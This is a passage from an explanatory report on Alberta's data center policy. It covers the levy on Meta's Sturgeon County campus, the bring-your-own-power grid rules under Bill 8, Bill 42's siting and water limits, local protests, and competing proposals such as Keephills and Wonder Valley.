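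The formula behind the zero rate was in the government's original bill in late 2025. *Amendments to Bill 12* (Legislative Assembly of Alberta, 2025) then changed it so that a data center with any grid connection paid at least 1%, even on power it generated itself. That version, described in *Alberta Advances Regulatory Changes to Facilitate Data Centre Development* (Ignasiak, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026), became law in December. In March 2026 the *Fiscal Measures Statutes Amendment Act, 2026* (Legislative Assembly of Alberta, 2026) reversed the change, backdated to 1 January. Some later summaries still give the old rule. In July, for example, *Data Centre Regulation In Alberta* (Hulecki, 2026) gave a rate of 1% for grid-connected data centers that generate their own power.

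The reversal matters a great deal for Meta. The table assumes that the new chips cost C$38 billion, the low-end estimate for a 1 GW campus, and that Greenlight supplies 90% of the electricity over a private line.

| Situation | Rate | Levy for the year, before any tax credit |
|---|---|---|
| All power from existing plants on the grid | 2.0% | C$342 million |
| Greenlight supplies 90%, current law | 0.2% | C$34 million |
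| Greenlight supplies 90%, law as of December 2025 | 1.1% | C$188 million |

Under current law, Meta's levy would fall by 90% when Greenlight opens. The first row is a maximum because Meta may still be filling the halls at that point. If Greenlight's power traveled through the public grid instead, it could qualify only for the 1% rate, and the levy would again be about C$188 million.

The zero rate rewards companies that do not rely on the grid, as the province wants. The association of Alberta's rural municipalities warned that the change could discourage data center developers from building power plants that also supply the grid, and some communities had been counting on those plants (RMA, 2026).

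### When the levy starts, and the credit against income tax

The levy starts on 31 December 2026 because it is based on the equipment in place at the end of each calendar year. Meta's campus will have no chips by then. If the first halls open in late 2028, Meta will owe its first levy for that year, with payment due 14 months later, at the end of February 2030.

The 2026 budget forecast C$102 million from the levy, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Alberta budget includes data centre levy, cybersecurity spending* (2026). Signal49 Research's *Soft Oil Prices Take a Toll on the Books* gives the first year as fiscal 2028–29. At the full 2% rate, C$102 million would require about C$11 billion of new equipment. That would fit a campus with less than a third of its chips installed, if the province counts the revenue when Meta owes it rather than when Meta pays it.

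How much of the levy Alberta keeps depends on the company's income tax. The levy is legally a tax credit, although the government calls it "fully deductible". A C$100 million credit can save a company the full C$100 million, whereas a deduction of that size would save it only C$8 million at Alberta's 8% general corporate rate, which Leyton's *Alberta Budget 2026* lists as unchanged. The table applies the credit to two imaginary companies.

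| | High Alberta tax | Low Alberta tax |
|---|---|---|
| Taxable income in Alberta | C$2 billion | C$125 million |
| Income tax before the credit | C$160 million | C$10 million |
| Levy | C$100 million | C$100 million |
| Income tax after the credit | C$60 million | 0 |
| Levy and income tax together | C$160 million | C$100 million |
| Extra revenue for Alberta | 0 | C$90 million |

The low-tax company does not get its unused C$90 million of credit back in cash, but can use it against income tax for the next seven years. The levy therefore works as a minimum tax. A company would need C$1.25 billion of taxable income in Alberta to fully offset a C$100 million levy. Law firms often write that the levy costs a company nothing once its data center is profitable, but this is true only if the profit is that large.

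Meta will probably be closer to the low-tax company. When Alberta consulted on the levy in 2025, its *Data Centre Levy* cited research that data centers pay little corporate tax in the province. Canadian provinces generally divide a company's taxable income according to its sales and payroll in each province. The campus will have few employees and mostly serve Meta's own products.

If so, the levy could bring in well over C$100 million a year while the campus runs on the grid, far more than the C$13.2 million left over in the province's total. The province may have assumed that Greenlight would be running, counted only the early chips, or expected Meta to use the credit. There is no way to tell without a breakdown, and the C$250 million could be too low for one year and much too high for another.

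The minister can also sign a separate agreement with an operator, lasting up to 25 years, that changes the amount due each year. The total must be at least what the normal formula would have produced under the law at the time of signing. The agreement could still let a company defer payments to later years, which would be valuable while it was spending billions on chips.

### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

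The province and Meta expect more than 3,000 construction workers at the peak and about 300 permanent employees, or one permanent job for every C$43 million of announced investment. Judging by Meta's other campuses, the permanent figure is at the top of the expected range.

The permanent jobs will take many years to provide as much work as construction. If the site averaged half its peak workforce of 3,000 for three years, construction would provide 4,500 person-years of work, which the 300 permanent employees would take 15 years to match. Many of the construction workers, however, will move on to other projects when their part is done.

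The province argues that the permanent jobs, for technicians, electricians and network engineers, pay well and don't depend on the price of oil, and that Alberta spent nothing to attract them. If these workers earned C$100,000 each, their wages would total C$30 million a year. The province also expects steady work for suppliers, because operators replace servers every few years and power plants need regular maintenance. It names local companies such as the cooling specialist CoolIT Systems as possible beneficiaries. The chips, which account for most of the replacement cost, will come from abroad.

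### Property tax

Mayor Hnatiw's estimate of C$40 million a year in property tax equals about 0.3% of the announced C$13 billion investment. That is a low rate for a building, but Alberta's municipalities do not tax the computers inside, and an assessor may value a data center at much less than it cost to build. The province will assess the campus as designated industrial property, and the county will collect the tax. Hnatiw's estimate is for the Meta project, and it is unclear whether it includes Greenlight, which will also pay property tax.

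This is probably the most dependable of the promised benefits, because it does not change with the price of gas, the source of Meta's electricity or the company's taxable profit. It goes to the community closest to the site, so Albertans elsewhere, who may pay more for electricity, get no direct share.

### Whether the project receives a subsidy

The province claims that Albertans pay "$0" toward data centers. It also claims that it is giving Meta's project no subsidy, grant, discounted power or guarantee, and no public evidence contradicts this. Meta is due to pay the standard transmission rates and the cost of its own connection, and private investors are paying for Greenlight. Alberta did not have to offer a sales tax exemption like Louisiana's, because it has no provincial sales tax.

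The levy's tax credit is also not much of a subsidy, because at most it cancels a tax that most other companies do not pay. The zero rate for power from outside the grid is closer to a tax preference. It is open to any data center, but Meta's campus stands to gain more from it than almost any other because it has a large power plant next door.

Meta could also receive less visible help from the county or the province. Municipalities can reduce or defer property tax for up to 15 years, according to Lexpert's *Alberta government to implement levy framework for large-scale data centres*. Neither Sturgeon County nor Meta has announced such an arrangement, and the mayor's estimate suggests that the county expects to collect substantial tax. The province could defer the levy through a separate agreement, but it has not announced one with Meta.

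The "$0" claim is much less convincing. EPCOR argues that other customers pay for a data center's early start through higher electricity prices, even though no money passes through the provincial budget. If the pool price rises by C$10 per MWh during the two years before Greenlight opens and retailers pass on the increase, a typical household will pay about C$108 more in total, after subtracting the transmission savings.

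## Public opposition and Alberta's data center laws

Besides the levy, Alberta has passed two main laws on data centers. Bill 8, from December 2025, changed how data centers get power from the grid. Bill 42, from December 2026, mainly covers where developers may build them and how much water the facilities may use. In the time between the two bills, Albertans protested at the legislature and in Sturgeon County, and the government presents Bill 42 as its answer to their concerns.

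### What Bill 8 changed

By October 2025, the AESO's data center queue had grown to more than 21,000 MW, according to *Data Centre Member Resource* (2026), a guide from the Rural Municipalities of Alberta (RMA). That was well above the province's record demand. The government introduced Bill 8 on 25 November 2025, and it received royal assent 16 days later.

Alberta law already required the AESO to give everyone in the market a reasonable opportunity to use the transmission system. The *Utilities Statutes Amendment Act, 2025* (Legislative Assembly of Alberta, 2025) keeps that duty but makes it subject to maintaining a reliable grid with adequate supply. This gives the AESO a stronger legal basis for making a large customer wait.

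As introduced, the bill lets the minister make regulations that define data centers, sort them into classes, set the terms of their grid access, specify when they must cut their electricity use, and exempt them from parts of the province's main electricity law. It contains no rule encouraging data centers to bring their own generation, although the Government of Alberta's *Powering new pathways for data centres* (2025) promoted it as a way to do so.

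### How "bring your own power" works

The minister's rules came on 9 June 2026 in the Data Centre Regulation. It covers data centers that draw 75 MW or more directly from the transmission network, and the AESO may lower that threshold to protect the grid. *Alberta's BYOG Framework* (Kennedy, Ignasiak et al., 2026) reports that the AESO had noticed more applications just below 75 MW. The AESO can now count neighboring or commonly owned data centers as one, and will do so for those on a shared site unless the developer shows that they are truly separate.

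A developer that wants priority has to "tether" its data center to a source of power:

1. The developer links its request for grid power to one or more power plants or storage projects. These do not have to be next to the data center, because they can supply the province's common pool.
2. Together, the plants must be able to supply at least the data center's maximum demand. They must be new, have added capacity, or have existing capacity that the AESO declares underused.
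3. The AESO handles the request ahead of those from large data centers without matching generation.
4. The data center may draw only as much as its plants can supply, and normally only after they are in service.

For example, a 600 MW data center tethered to a gas plant with two 300 MW units could draw 300 MW once the first unit was running and 600 MW once both were. If the developer canceled the second unit, the data center would be limited to 300 MW.

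When the government introduced Bill 8, then utilities minister Nathan Neudorf suggested that developers might have to build more generation than they needed, according to Ignasiak and colleagues. The regulation requires only as much generation as they need. It also counts underused plants, so some of the matching power can come from existing plants. Capital Power would probably use its spare capacity at Genesee this way.

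The regulation allows any kind of generation or storage, but the AESO limited its draft process to gas plants. It plans to reconsider the limit at each round of applications, roughly every nine months. The Pembina Institute has complained that the process accepts only gas, which the AESO could change without a new law.

A tethered data center can get temporary grid service, called bridging, for up to three years before its power plant is ready, provided the AUC has already approved the plant. The AESO proposed a limit of 1,600 MW for all bridged data centers together, a third more than the 1,200 MW in the AESO's first phase. The electricity retailer EPCOR warned that letting data centers start early through bridging would almost certainly raise prices.

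In return, bridged data centers must cut their power use before any other customer if the AESO expects a shortage. In a more severe shortage, all large data centers, even those whose own plants are running, must cut back before homes and other businesses do. Kennedy and colleagues advise developers to install backup power if they want "five nine" reliability, which means having power 99.999% of the time, or all but about five minutes a year.

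*Connecting Data Centres to the Grid* (Slipp, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) calls this order of priority a significant departure from the open access that most other provinces offer. It also notes that the AUC may not consider whether the AESO's new data center rules support a fair, efficient and openly competitive market, as it must for most market rules. This speeds up approval but removes a check that other power companies could have relied on.

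The AESO's proposed application fee is C$15,000 per MW, which it would refund when the developer signs a contract. The first-phase deposit was about C$140,000 per MW, so the cost of holding a place for a 500 MW project would fall from about C$70 million to C$7.5 million. The AESO will also score each developer's credit rating, experience, equipment orders and permits, which should do more than the fee to discourage speculative requests.

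### Who pays for grid upgrades

The Government of Alberta says in *Alberta's data centre opportunity* that developers must pay for the upgrades they require, and RMA's *Bill 8* (2025) describes this as one of the bill's purposes. The principle is easy to apply to the line between a data center and the nearest substation, because nobody else needs that line.

It is harder to decide how much a data center should pay for the rest of the network. For example, if the AESO has to spend C$200 million on a stronger line because of a new data center, but the line also lets a wind farm sell more power and prevents outages in a nearby town, the data center could owe all or part of the cost. Bill 8 as introduced has no formula for dividing the cost, and Hulecki found in July 2026 that the province had not announced a detailed approach.

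The answer matters little for Meta's first 970 MW, because the existing network can carry that load and Meta is paying for its own connection. It matters more for the projects still in the queue.

### Protests at the legislature and in Sturgeon County

On 27 June 2026, opponents of AI data centers protested at the legislature in Edmonton. A photograph in Ekelund (2026), *Province says new data centre policies will address Albertans’ concern*, shows a sign that reads "No data centres, save our water". The AUC had approved the Greenlight plant two days before the protest, and Meta announced its campus 11 days after it.

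Premier Danielle Smith spent much of her radio call-in show on 11 July reassuring Albertans about the campus. She said its closed-loop cooling means it won't draw water from the surrounding area (The Canadian Press, *Alberta premier offers reassurances on massive Meta data centre during radio show*, 2026). Her claim is slightly too strong, because the campus will still need some water for purposes other than cooling.

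Despite the reassurance, people protested against the campus on 2 August in Morinville, a town surrounded by Sturgeon County. *Dozens protest Meta’s plan for massive data centre in northern Alberta county* (Baig, 2026) reported dozens of protesters, while *Albertans Rally Against Meta’s Massive $13 Billion AI Data Centre* (Qureshi, 2026) reported hundreds. Baig's story was online shortly after noon, so the crowd may have grown afterward.

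Residents criticized provincial officials at a town hall about the campus on 20 August, according to CTV News' *Alberta's data centre plans under fire from residents* (2026). Meta had broken ground six weeks earlier, so officials could use the meeting to explain the project, but it came too late for residents to influence the choice of site.

The AUC's case on the Synapse plant in Olds had shown that opposition extended beyond one county. *Municipalities grapple with communicating about data centres* (Swensrude, 2026) reported that by October, public opposition to data centers was growing as fast as demand for them, and an Edmonton communications company was helping municipalities discuss them with residents.

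### How well the objections fit Meta's campus

Water use is one of the weaker objections to this project because the campus uses dry cooling, though water is the most visible complaint on the protest signs. Noise is a stronger objection because the cooling fans run hardest on hot days, when people are most likely to have their windows open. The distance to the nearest farm will reduce the noise there, but Meta's announcement included no noise levels.

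The objection about electricity bills is stronger, at least until Greenlight opens, and it applies to people far from the county. Residents also have good reason to complain about consultation, since Meta confirmed its plans only after work on the land had begun.

Farmers' groups worry about losing good soil, though not all of them oppose data centers. Scott Jespersen, chair of the growers' organization Alberta Grains, said protecting farmland "doesn't mean saying no to development" and asked for care in choosing sites. Sturgeon County zoned Meta's land for heavy industry decades ago, so the campus is a poor example of protected farmland becoming a data center. But farming had continued on some of the industrial land, including most of the Greenlight site next door.

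First Nations have separate concerns, including treaty rights and the combined effect of many industrial projects. The Enoch Cree and Ermineskin Cree visit to the Greenlight site in 2025 was about the power plant, so it does not show that either nation supports the data center. Government of Alberta guidance on approvals lists Indigenous consultation only "where required". A project on private land can therefore involve less consultation than one on public land, even if its water use or emissions affect a wider area.

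The mayor, Alanna Hnatiw, has been the campus's most prominent local supporter, mainly because of the property tax and the new power plant. But in November she said that the county, while "encouraged by the progress" on provincial rules, still wanted action on the combined effects of projects on roads, emissions, public engagement, responsible use of AI, digital privacy and digital sovereignty. Residents have also complained about several of these issues.

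The opposition New Democrats have focused on cost. Their agriculture critic, Heather Sweet, questioned whether the province's rules would stop data centers from raising electricity bills, especially if developers build many smaller ones. Smith replied that projects that add new power generation should have priority and that better technology could reduce their need for cooling water, according to Calgary Dispatch's *Alberta passes data centre bill as debate over electricity costs continues* (2026). Her point about new generation applies only to data centers large enough to fall under the bring-your-own-power rules.

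### Bill 42: the promises and the text

The Alberta government tabled Bill 42 on 18 November 2026, when 70 data center proposals were under consideration in the province, according to Global News' *Alberta proposes data centre buffer zone near homes*. The bill also deals with oil and gas wells, illegal dumping and forestry. It received royal assent on 3 December, but its data center sections will take effect only when the government proclaims them.

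The Government of Alberta's *New restrictions on data centres* (2026) lists together what the bill and "supporting regulations" would do, and many people thought the whole list was in the bill. The table separates the bill's measures from those in the regulations.

| Subject | In the act | Left to regulations or AUC rules |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The AUC oversees data centers above a size threshold | The threshold, which the government intends to set at 10 MW |
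| Distance from homes | A framework for limits on location | The 600 meters, and when a different distance may apply |
| Farmland | A framework for limits on location | The protected soil classes and the ban on irrigated land |
| Water and heat | Support for provincial standards | How much cooling water a site may use, and what it must do with its heat |
| Electricity costs | A new "Data Centre Designation" | Which projects qualify and on what terms |
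| Pollution fines | A maximum of C$6 million for a corporation | – |
| Projects under way | Possible exemptions from some limits on location | How far along a project must be |

Alberta's proposed buffer would require 600 meters between a large data center and the nearest home. A 600-meter radius around one farmhouse covers about 280 acres, so scattered houses could rule out a lot of rural land. Municipalities could seek a different distance through the Alberta Utilities Commission (AUC) where local plans support compatible development, according to Calgary Dispatch's *Alberta proposes 600-metre buffer for large data centres* (2026).

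Nate Glubish, the technology minister, told Ekelund that the change would assure places like Olds that "this can never happen in their backyard", without months of waiting for a regulator. The AUC had already refused the Olds plant under the old rules, so the buffer mainly makes a refusal faster and more certain. That still helps residents, who would otherwise have to prepare for a hearing.

**Farmland.** Canadian soil surveys rate land from Class 1, the best for crops, to Class 7. Alberta's government wants to keep large data centers off Classes 1 and 2, and off Class 3 in municipalities that have nothing better. It estimates that this would protect about 14 million acres, roughly 9% of Alberta. All irrigated land would be off limits too.

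**Water and heat.** The province wants a standard that brings cooling water use "close to zero". It also wants developers to design their sites so that greenhouses, factories or homes can use the waste heat. The buffer between data centers and homes conflicts somewhat with this second aim, because heat is expensive to pipe over long distances. Nearby greenhouses or factories are more likely customers.

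The Alberta government presents the new Data Centre Designation as protection for households, because developers that use it would have to pay for their own power infrastructure. Kennedy and colleagues had written in July that the province was developing the designation to make it easier for companies to supply a data center from a power plant on the same site, which Alberta's laws make difficult. Both descriptions can be accurate, but the second better explains why developers want the designation.

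The maximum fine of C$6 million is for serious contamination, and polluters must also pay for the cleanup. By itself, the fine would be a small deterrent for the largest projects, since it equals less than 0.05% of the announced cost of Meta's campus.

### The critics' case and the government's reply

MacPherson found that the bill lacked almost all of the specific protections provincial leaders had promised. Some legal analysts also argued that the bill could have provided meaningful safeguards, according to CTV News' *Alberta failed to provide meaningful safeguards for data centres* (2026). Jorden Dye, director of the Business Renewable Centre of Canada, welcomed the limits on water but told Ekelund that the bill did not do enough to address other environmental concerns.

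The government does not claim that the act contains every number, and its announcement said regulations would follow. Glubish argued that the policies came from what Albertans had told the government. Canadian governments commonly leave numbers to regulations, partly because they can then correct the numbers without returning to the legislature.

Bill 8's regulation came six months after royal assent and contained real obligations, which supports the government's case. But a month later, the promise that developers would pay for transmission upgrades still had no detailed rules. If Bill 42 moves at the same speed, its first regulations will arrive around June 2027, and some of the promised protections could take longer. The critics are right that until then Albertans have no legal right to the promised 600-meter buffer. A later cabinet could also shorten the distance without a vote in the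 legislature.

The other main criticism is about who regulates data centers. Municipalities have controlled them through zoning and development permits, which cover things like building height, site coverage and distance from property lines, as Parkland County's *What are Data Centres?* explains. The AUC has approved only the power plants and power lines, but under Bill 42 it will become the main regulator of the data centers too.

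That could weaken councils that want stricter rules than the province's. On 17 November, a day before the government tabled the bill, Calgary's council voted to work on its own land-use rules and to consider a temporary pause on new applications. It is not yet clear whether the new law would override such a pause.

Glubish replies that the AUC would hold data centers to the same noise and light standards as power plants. There is a good argument for this, since few rural counties have their own experts on industrial noise and the commission has already refused a project in Olds. The change could also help residents whose council favors a data center. In Sturgeon County, for example, an AUC process might have given neighbors a formal chance to question Meta. The province has not decided whether the commission will hold hearings on data centers or who may take part, and how much residents lose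 or gain will depend on both.

Supporters of the bill include Avik Dey of Capital Power, who said it would build the "investment certainty" that developers need. His company hopes to attract a data center to Genesee, so it has an interest in a single set of provincial rules. Dan Daley, the mayor of Olds, had less to gain from a new project and said the measures "appear to strike a reasonable balance".

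### New rules for data centers on local grids

The bring-your-own-power regulation applies to data centers connected directly to the transmission network. A developer could avoid it by connecting to a local distribution line, and several medium-sized sites could together add as much demand as one large one. Sweet had raised a similar problem.

On 2 December 2026, the day after the legislature passed Bill 42, the AESO announced a plan to close the gap. Calgary Dispatch reported that a data center on a local grid would also have to come with new generation equal to its load and meet comparable technical standards for power quality and for staying connected through faults. Local grid companies would file a separate request for each data center so that the AESO could see where the demand was coming from.

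The AESO would also require these data centers to operate for at least a year before their developers could ask to move them to the transmission network. That should discourage developers from using a quick local connection to bypass the main queue.

Ontario already applies its technical requirements to data centers of more than 10 MW on local grids, according to Slipp and colleagues. The AESO plans to ask the AUC for expedited approval in January 2027. It has not decided how to treat projects already partway through the process, so developers with current applications cannot be sure which rules will apply to their projects.

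### Which rules apply to Meta

Meta obtained its grid contract before the 2026 regulation, and construction began before Bill 42. Most of the new limits therefore apply more to its competitors than to the announced campus, though an expansion would have less protection from them.

| Rule | The campus as announced | An expansion to 1,800 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Matching generation for grid power | No | Yes, for any grid capacity above 970 MW |
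| Cutting use before other customers in a shortage | Probably | Probably |
| AESO's technical requirements | Yes | Yes |
| Distance from homes and farmland limits | Probably exempt | Depends on the regulations |
| Water and heat standards | Depends on the regulations | Probably |
| Planned rules for local grids | No | No |

The exemption from the matching rule means Meta needs neither a matching plant nor bridging. A developer asking for 970 MW from the grid today would need at least 970 MW of new or underused generation to get priority, slightly more than the 932 MW Greenlight will produce. To start before its plant was finished, it would need bridging and would use up about 61% of the proposed 1,600 MW limit. It would also be among the first customers to lose power in a shortage.

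Meta could still have to cut its power use before other customers in an emergency. Kennedy and colleagues describe this duty as covering all large data centers, and the campus is far above 75 MW. Slipp and colleagues mention the duty only for bridged and tethered data centers, and Meta's is formally neither. The broader reading matches the government's description, in which data centers reduce their use before Albertans and essential services do. Before 2030, an order to cut back could leave the campus on backup power. After that, Greenlight should be able to keep most of the campus running.

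Slipp and colleagues say the AESO's technical requirements cover all existing and future data centers on the transmission network, so Meta's earlier contract does not exempt the company.

The province says Bill 42's new limits will not cover projects that have their development permits and are well into construction, according to Calgary Dispatch. *Alberta proposes new limits on where data centres can go* (Friesen, 2026) also reports exceptions for some projects already underway. Weisberg found construction at Meta's site well underway in September, two months before the government tabled the bill. Meta should therefore qualify for an exemption, but the county's May permit was only for grading, and the regulations will decide which permits and what stage of construction are enough.

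Even if Meta failed to qualify, the campus would meet the distance rule, because the nearest farm is twice the minimum distance away. It might not meet the farmland rule, because the soil under it could be good enough to be protected despite the industrial zoning.

The possible exemptions cover limits on location, so the campus could still have to meet the water and heat standards. Its dry cooling should meet almost any water standard. Heat recovery would be a bigger change, since Meta's announcement includes no plan to reuse the heat. Meta might need to add some pipe connections if the site only had to be able to supply heat, but would also need to find customers and lay pipelines to them if it had to deliver it.

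Expansion halls may not count as already under construction, even though they would stand on land Meta owns. Arranging their electricity would be easier if Greenlight's owners built the second half of the plant, because power sent directly to the campus needs no grid allocation. If the owners sent the power to the grid instead, the new units, which already have the AUC approval that bridging requires, could serve as matching generation.

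## Other data center projects in Alberta

Alberta's government was trying to attract companies like Meta well before July 2026. In December 2024 it published a strategy for AI data centers and set a target of C$100 billion in investment within five years, though the property journalist Monte Stewart gives the deadline as 2030. Developers have since proposed dozens of projects, some much larger than Meta's, but few have come close to construction.

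### What the C$100 billion is meant to achieve

Alberta produces about 60% of Canada's natural gas, and its government wants to earn more from that gas than the price of the fuel. On its website, the government describes AI data centers as "turning Alberta energy into something the whole world is lining up to buy".

The Government of Alberta also cites an estimate by Studio Energy that C$2 worth of gas, or one gigajoule, produces about C$2,100 of AI output. This looks far too high. At the Greenlight plant's efficiency, a gigajoule of gas generates about 0.14 MWh of electricity, which implies almost C$15,000 of AI output per MWh. A 1,000 MW campus would then produce about C$118 billion (US$83 billion) of output a year, roughly a third of Meta's current total revenue. Whatever the true figure is, most of the money would go to the company that owns the chips.

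The target is much easier to reach if the province counts the value of the chips. Without chips, Meta's announced investment and the Greenlight plant total C$17.6 billion, so Alberta would need almost five more projects of that combined size. If chips are included, one finished campus and its plant could be worth about C$85 billion, which is most of the target.

In *Destination of Choice for Data Centres*, Invest Alberta says the province offers gas, a cold climate, low corporate taxes, industrial leases 22% cheaper than the national average, and Canada's only deregulated power market. It also says the AUC has cut its review times by an average of 30% since 2020.

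The gas and the power market are probably the most important of these. Much of Canada is cold, but in Alberta a data center can sign a contract directly with a generator or pay investors to build it a plant, and Meta did both.

Invest Alberta has a weaker case on water. It describes the supply as abundant and says numerous sites have enough for data centers of up to 1,000 MW, but in 2006 the province closed three southern river basins, the Bow, Oldman and South Saskatchewan, to new surface water licenses. A developer there has to buy an existing license, and the province can hold back up to 10% of the transferred water for the rivers. A large data center with cooling towers would have trouble finding enough water around Calgary.

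### How five projects compare

The table compares Meta's campus with four other proposals, based on the latest reports up to November 2026.

| | Meta, Sturgeon County | Keephills | Wonder Valley | Synapse, Olds | Rocky View County |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed size | 1,000 MW, perhaps 1,800 MW | 230 MW, perhaps 1,600 MW | 7,500 MW | 10 buildings, with a 1,400 MW plant | 1,100 acres |
| Named customer | Meta | No | No | None known | None known |
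| Land | Meta owns it | TransAlta's own site | Purchase agreement with the municipality | Site inside the town | Site chosen |
| Local approval | Industrial zoning and a grading permit | Rezoned | Redesignated, no permit applications | Unclear | Refused |
| Approved power plant | Yes | Existing gas plant next door | Unclear | Refused | None known |
| Grid allocation | 970 MW | 230 MW | No | No | No |
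| Construction | Under way | No | No | No | No |

### Keephills, the nearest rival

TransAlta's project is the only other one with a share of the AESO's 1,200 MW limit. The site is directly south of the company's Keephills gas plant, about 70 kilometers west of Edmonton. In February 2026, TransAlta signed a memorandum of understanding with the pension fund manager CPP Investments and the investment company Brookfield (TransAlta, 2026). The memorandum covers a long-term power contract for about 230 MW and possible growth to 1 GW, both subject to binding agreements that the partners had not yet reached.

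By November the project had been named the Boreal Technology Hub and its maximum size had grown to 1,600 MW, according to *TransAlta gathering community input on potential new Alberta data centre* (Krugel, 2026). Only the first 230 MW has a grid allocation. *TransAlta’s 1,600-MW data-centre proposal draws scrutiny west of Edmonton* (Calgary Dispatch, 2026) notes that 1,600 MW is prospective capacity, not confirmed consumption.

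Parkland County changed its land-use plan and zoning for the site in September 2025. The changes allow a data center there in principle, but the partners would still need a development permit for a specific project. TransAlta tells residents that the memorandum "does not mean a new data centre is being built at this time".

The project's big advantage is its existing power plant, so the first phase does not have to wait for new gas turbines. It also seems to have local goodwill. About 180 people came to a four-hour open house in the fall, and TransAlta's chief executive, Joel Hunter, said there were no protests, only questions about noise, water and data centers. TransAlta has operated in the area for more than 70 years.

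A year after TransAlta secured the 230 MW, no company that owns chips had publicly agreed to use it. The AESO's preference for advanced projects has worked for Meta's 81% of the limit, but the other 19% still has no announced customer.

### Wonder Valley and the search for a tenant

Wonder Valley is by far the largest data center proposed in Alberta. The Canadian investor and television personality Kevin O'Leary announced it in December 2024 for a site south of Grande Prairie, in the province's northwest. It would draw 7.5 GW, which is more than five times as much power as Edmonton uses and 59% of Alberta's record demand. If gas plants as efficient as Greenlight supplied all of it, they would burn about 1.2 billion cubic feet of gas a day, about 12% of the province's production.

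Wonder Valley's announced cost is C$70 billion, or C$9.3 million per MW, compared with C$13 million per MW for Meta's campus without its power plant. The project would also need to pay for several gigawatts of generation, so either its announced cost is too low or its planned size is too ambitious.

Wonder Valley still had no publicly announced tenant in October 2026, and the local planning department had received no permit applications, according to reporting in *The Verge* quoted in *Alberta's 'Wonder Valley' Is Still Just a Thought* (Heer, 2026). The municipality had redesignated the land for industry. The Energy Mix's *'Release the O'Leary Files'* (2026) covers a redacted agreement for O'Leary's company to buy the land.

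Paul Palandjian, the chief executive of O'Leary Digital, calls the lack of a tenant a "chicken-and-egg problem". Lenders want a tenant before they finance construction, while tenants want land, power and permits before they sign. He says the largest technology companies won't talk to a developer that cannot show how it would open its first data centers by mid-2028.

That date is very hard to meet with a new gas plant like Greenlight, which will take at least four years from its owners' investment decision to opening. A customer that wants hundreds of megawatts in 2028 therefore needs grid power, and Meta and TransAlta hold all of the AESO's first phase. Smaller gas generators are quicker to install, and the AESO's proposed temporary service could help a developer whose plant already has approval. But Wonder Valley has no obvious way to get gigawatts by then.

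The project also faces three court challenges from Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation, which has about 4,000 members and is not in Sturgeon County. They are the subject of Weisberg (2026), in *Kevin O’Leary-backed data centre campus facing 3 judicial reviews by First Nation*:

- The first, from 2025, contests a water license. A court was due to hear it in December 2026.
- The September 2026 challenge is to the province's decision to exempt the project from an environmental impact assessment, which the First Nation calls "irrational".
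- The October 2026 challenge concerns consultation. The province chose the lowest level, which gave the First Nation 15 working days to respond to project plans.

The First Nation argues that its treaty rights and traplines extend well beyond its reserve, and its chief, Sheldon Sunshine, is worried about drought and the heat from the site. Its complaint about consultation looks reasonable, since 15 working days is very little time to study the effects of a 7.5 GW project. The province considers such assessments unnecessary for data centers. Legal experts told Weisberg that assessments could prevent court battles. An assessment might well take less time than the lawsuits, which matters to a developer trying to open by 2028.

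### Two refusals

Synapse wanted to build its campus inside Olds, a mostly agricultural community north of Calgary. *When big data comes to a small town* (Krugel, 2026) describes the black and white lawn signs that had spread through the town and surrounding acreages by July. *The Making of an AI Data Centre Warrior* (Nikiforuk, 2026) profiles Bek MacIntosh, a resident who helped organize the opposition.

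On 17 August, the Alberta Utilities Commission rejected the gas plant for a planned data center campus in Olds (BNN Bloomberg, *Alberta Utilities Commission rejects power plant for Olds, Alta., data centre plan*, 2026). The campus had no grid allocation either, so the decision left it without electricity.

The project in Rocky View County, near Calgary, failed at an earlier stage. On 9 September 2025, the county council rejected both the area plan and the zoning change that the 1,100-acre campus needed. The developer had also considered generating power on the site, but even AUC approval of a power plant would not have allowed the project to go ahead there.

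The Canadian company eStruxture has run a 26 MW data center in Rocky View County since 2023, and its cooling uses no water, according to Alberta Data Centre Watch's *Alberta Data Centre Projects & Map*. Meta's campus will have nearly 40 times that capacity. A council can reasonably accept a data center of eStruxture's size but refuse one that would change the use of 1,100 acres.

The province presents the Rocky View decision as proof that its process can reject projects. Its only other example is an application for a data center's power plant, which the AUC closed in March 2026 because it did not meet the filing requirements. The developer resubmitted it four weeks later, so the closure was only a delay. The Olds decision is much better evidence, because the AUC refused a project after considering its merits.

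### The connection queue

On 30 July 2026, data centers seeking a connection to Alberta's grid had asked for about 19,565 MW, down from more than 21,000 MW in October 2025. By October 2026 the total had risen to 26,800 MW, according to FlossyPurse Studios' *Alberta data centres, tracked* (2026). FlossyPurse is a small private business that uses a software agent to check the Alberta Electric System Operator's list every month, so its figure is less authoritative than the province's.

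The October total is 22 times the AESO's 1,200 MW limit and more than twice Alberta's record demand. The Government of Alberta cautions alongside its own figure that "requests are not approvals".

Counts of projects vary even more than counts of megawatts:

- FlossyPurse tracks 33 announced projects, including two already running.
- The province was working with about 25 proponents on roughly 50 potential sites, according to Howey (2026), in *Decoding Alberta’s AI data centres*, who notes that the number changes as proposals come and go.
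- Alberta Data Centre Watch has 71 records, but they include operating sites, inactive ones and cryptocurrency mines.

Proposed AI data centers in Alberta would use more than 100 times as much electricity as the province's existing data centers, according to a new map described in *Alberta Woman Maps Out the Facts About Power-Hungry Data Centres* (MacPherson, 2026). If the proposals on the map total about as much as the July queue, existing data centers draw less than 200 MW combined, and Meta's first gigawatt alone would be at least five times that.

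### Why most of the queue will not be built

A data center company looking for one site may talk to several developers, each with its own request in the queue for grid power. When the company chooses one, the other requests are left without a customer. Going by Palandjian's account of what tenants demand, developers apply before they have a tenant because the request is part of what they are selling.

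Developers also tend to ask for the largest size a site could reach. *The Verge* calls the results "paper data centers", speculative projects announced at their maximum theoretical capacity to attract a tenant. Keephills has 230 MW of grid capacity but was announced at seven times that size.

In late 2025, Data District, part of a Swiss asset manager, announced four Alberta data centers with a combined 240 MW, at a cost of about C$1.3 billion. It planned to begin building in Olds in 2026 and in Bonnyville in 2027. Shares in its power supplier, Technologies New Energy, rose 8.3% on the news, according to The Deep Dive's *Swiss-Backed Firm Announces $1.3B Data Center Development in Alberta*. The companies also described a pipeline of more than 1 GW, but the C$1.3 billion cannot cover that much, since it would come to only C$1.3 million per MW, a tenth of Meta's cost per MW.

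In the first phase of the AESO's process, the projects that qualified made up only about 30% of the megawatts that data centers had requested, which gives some idea of how many requests are serious.

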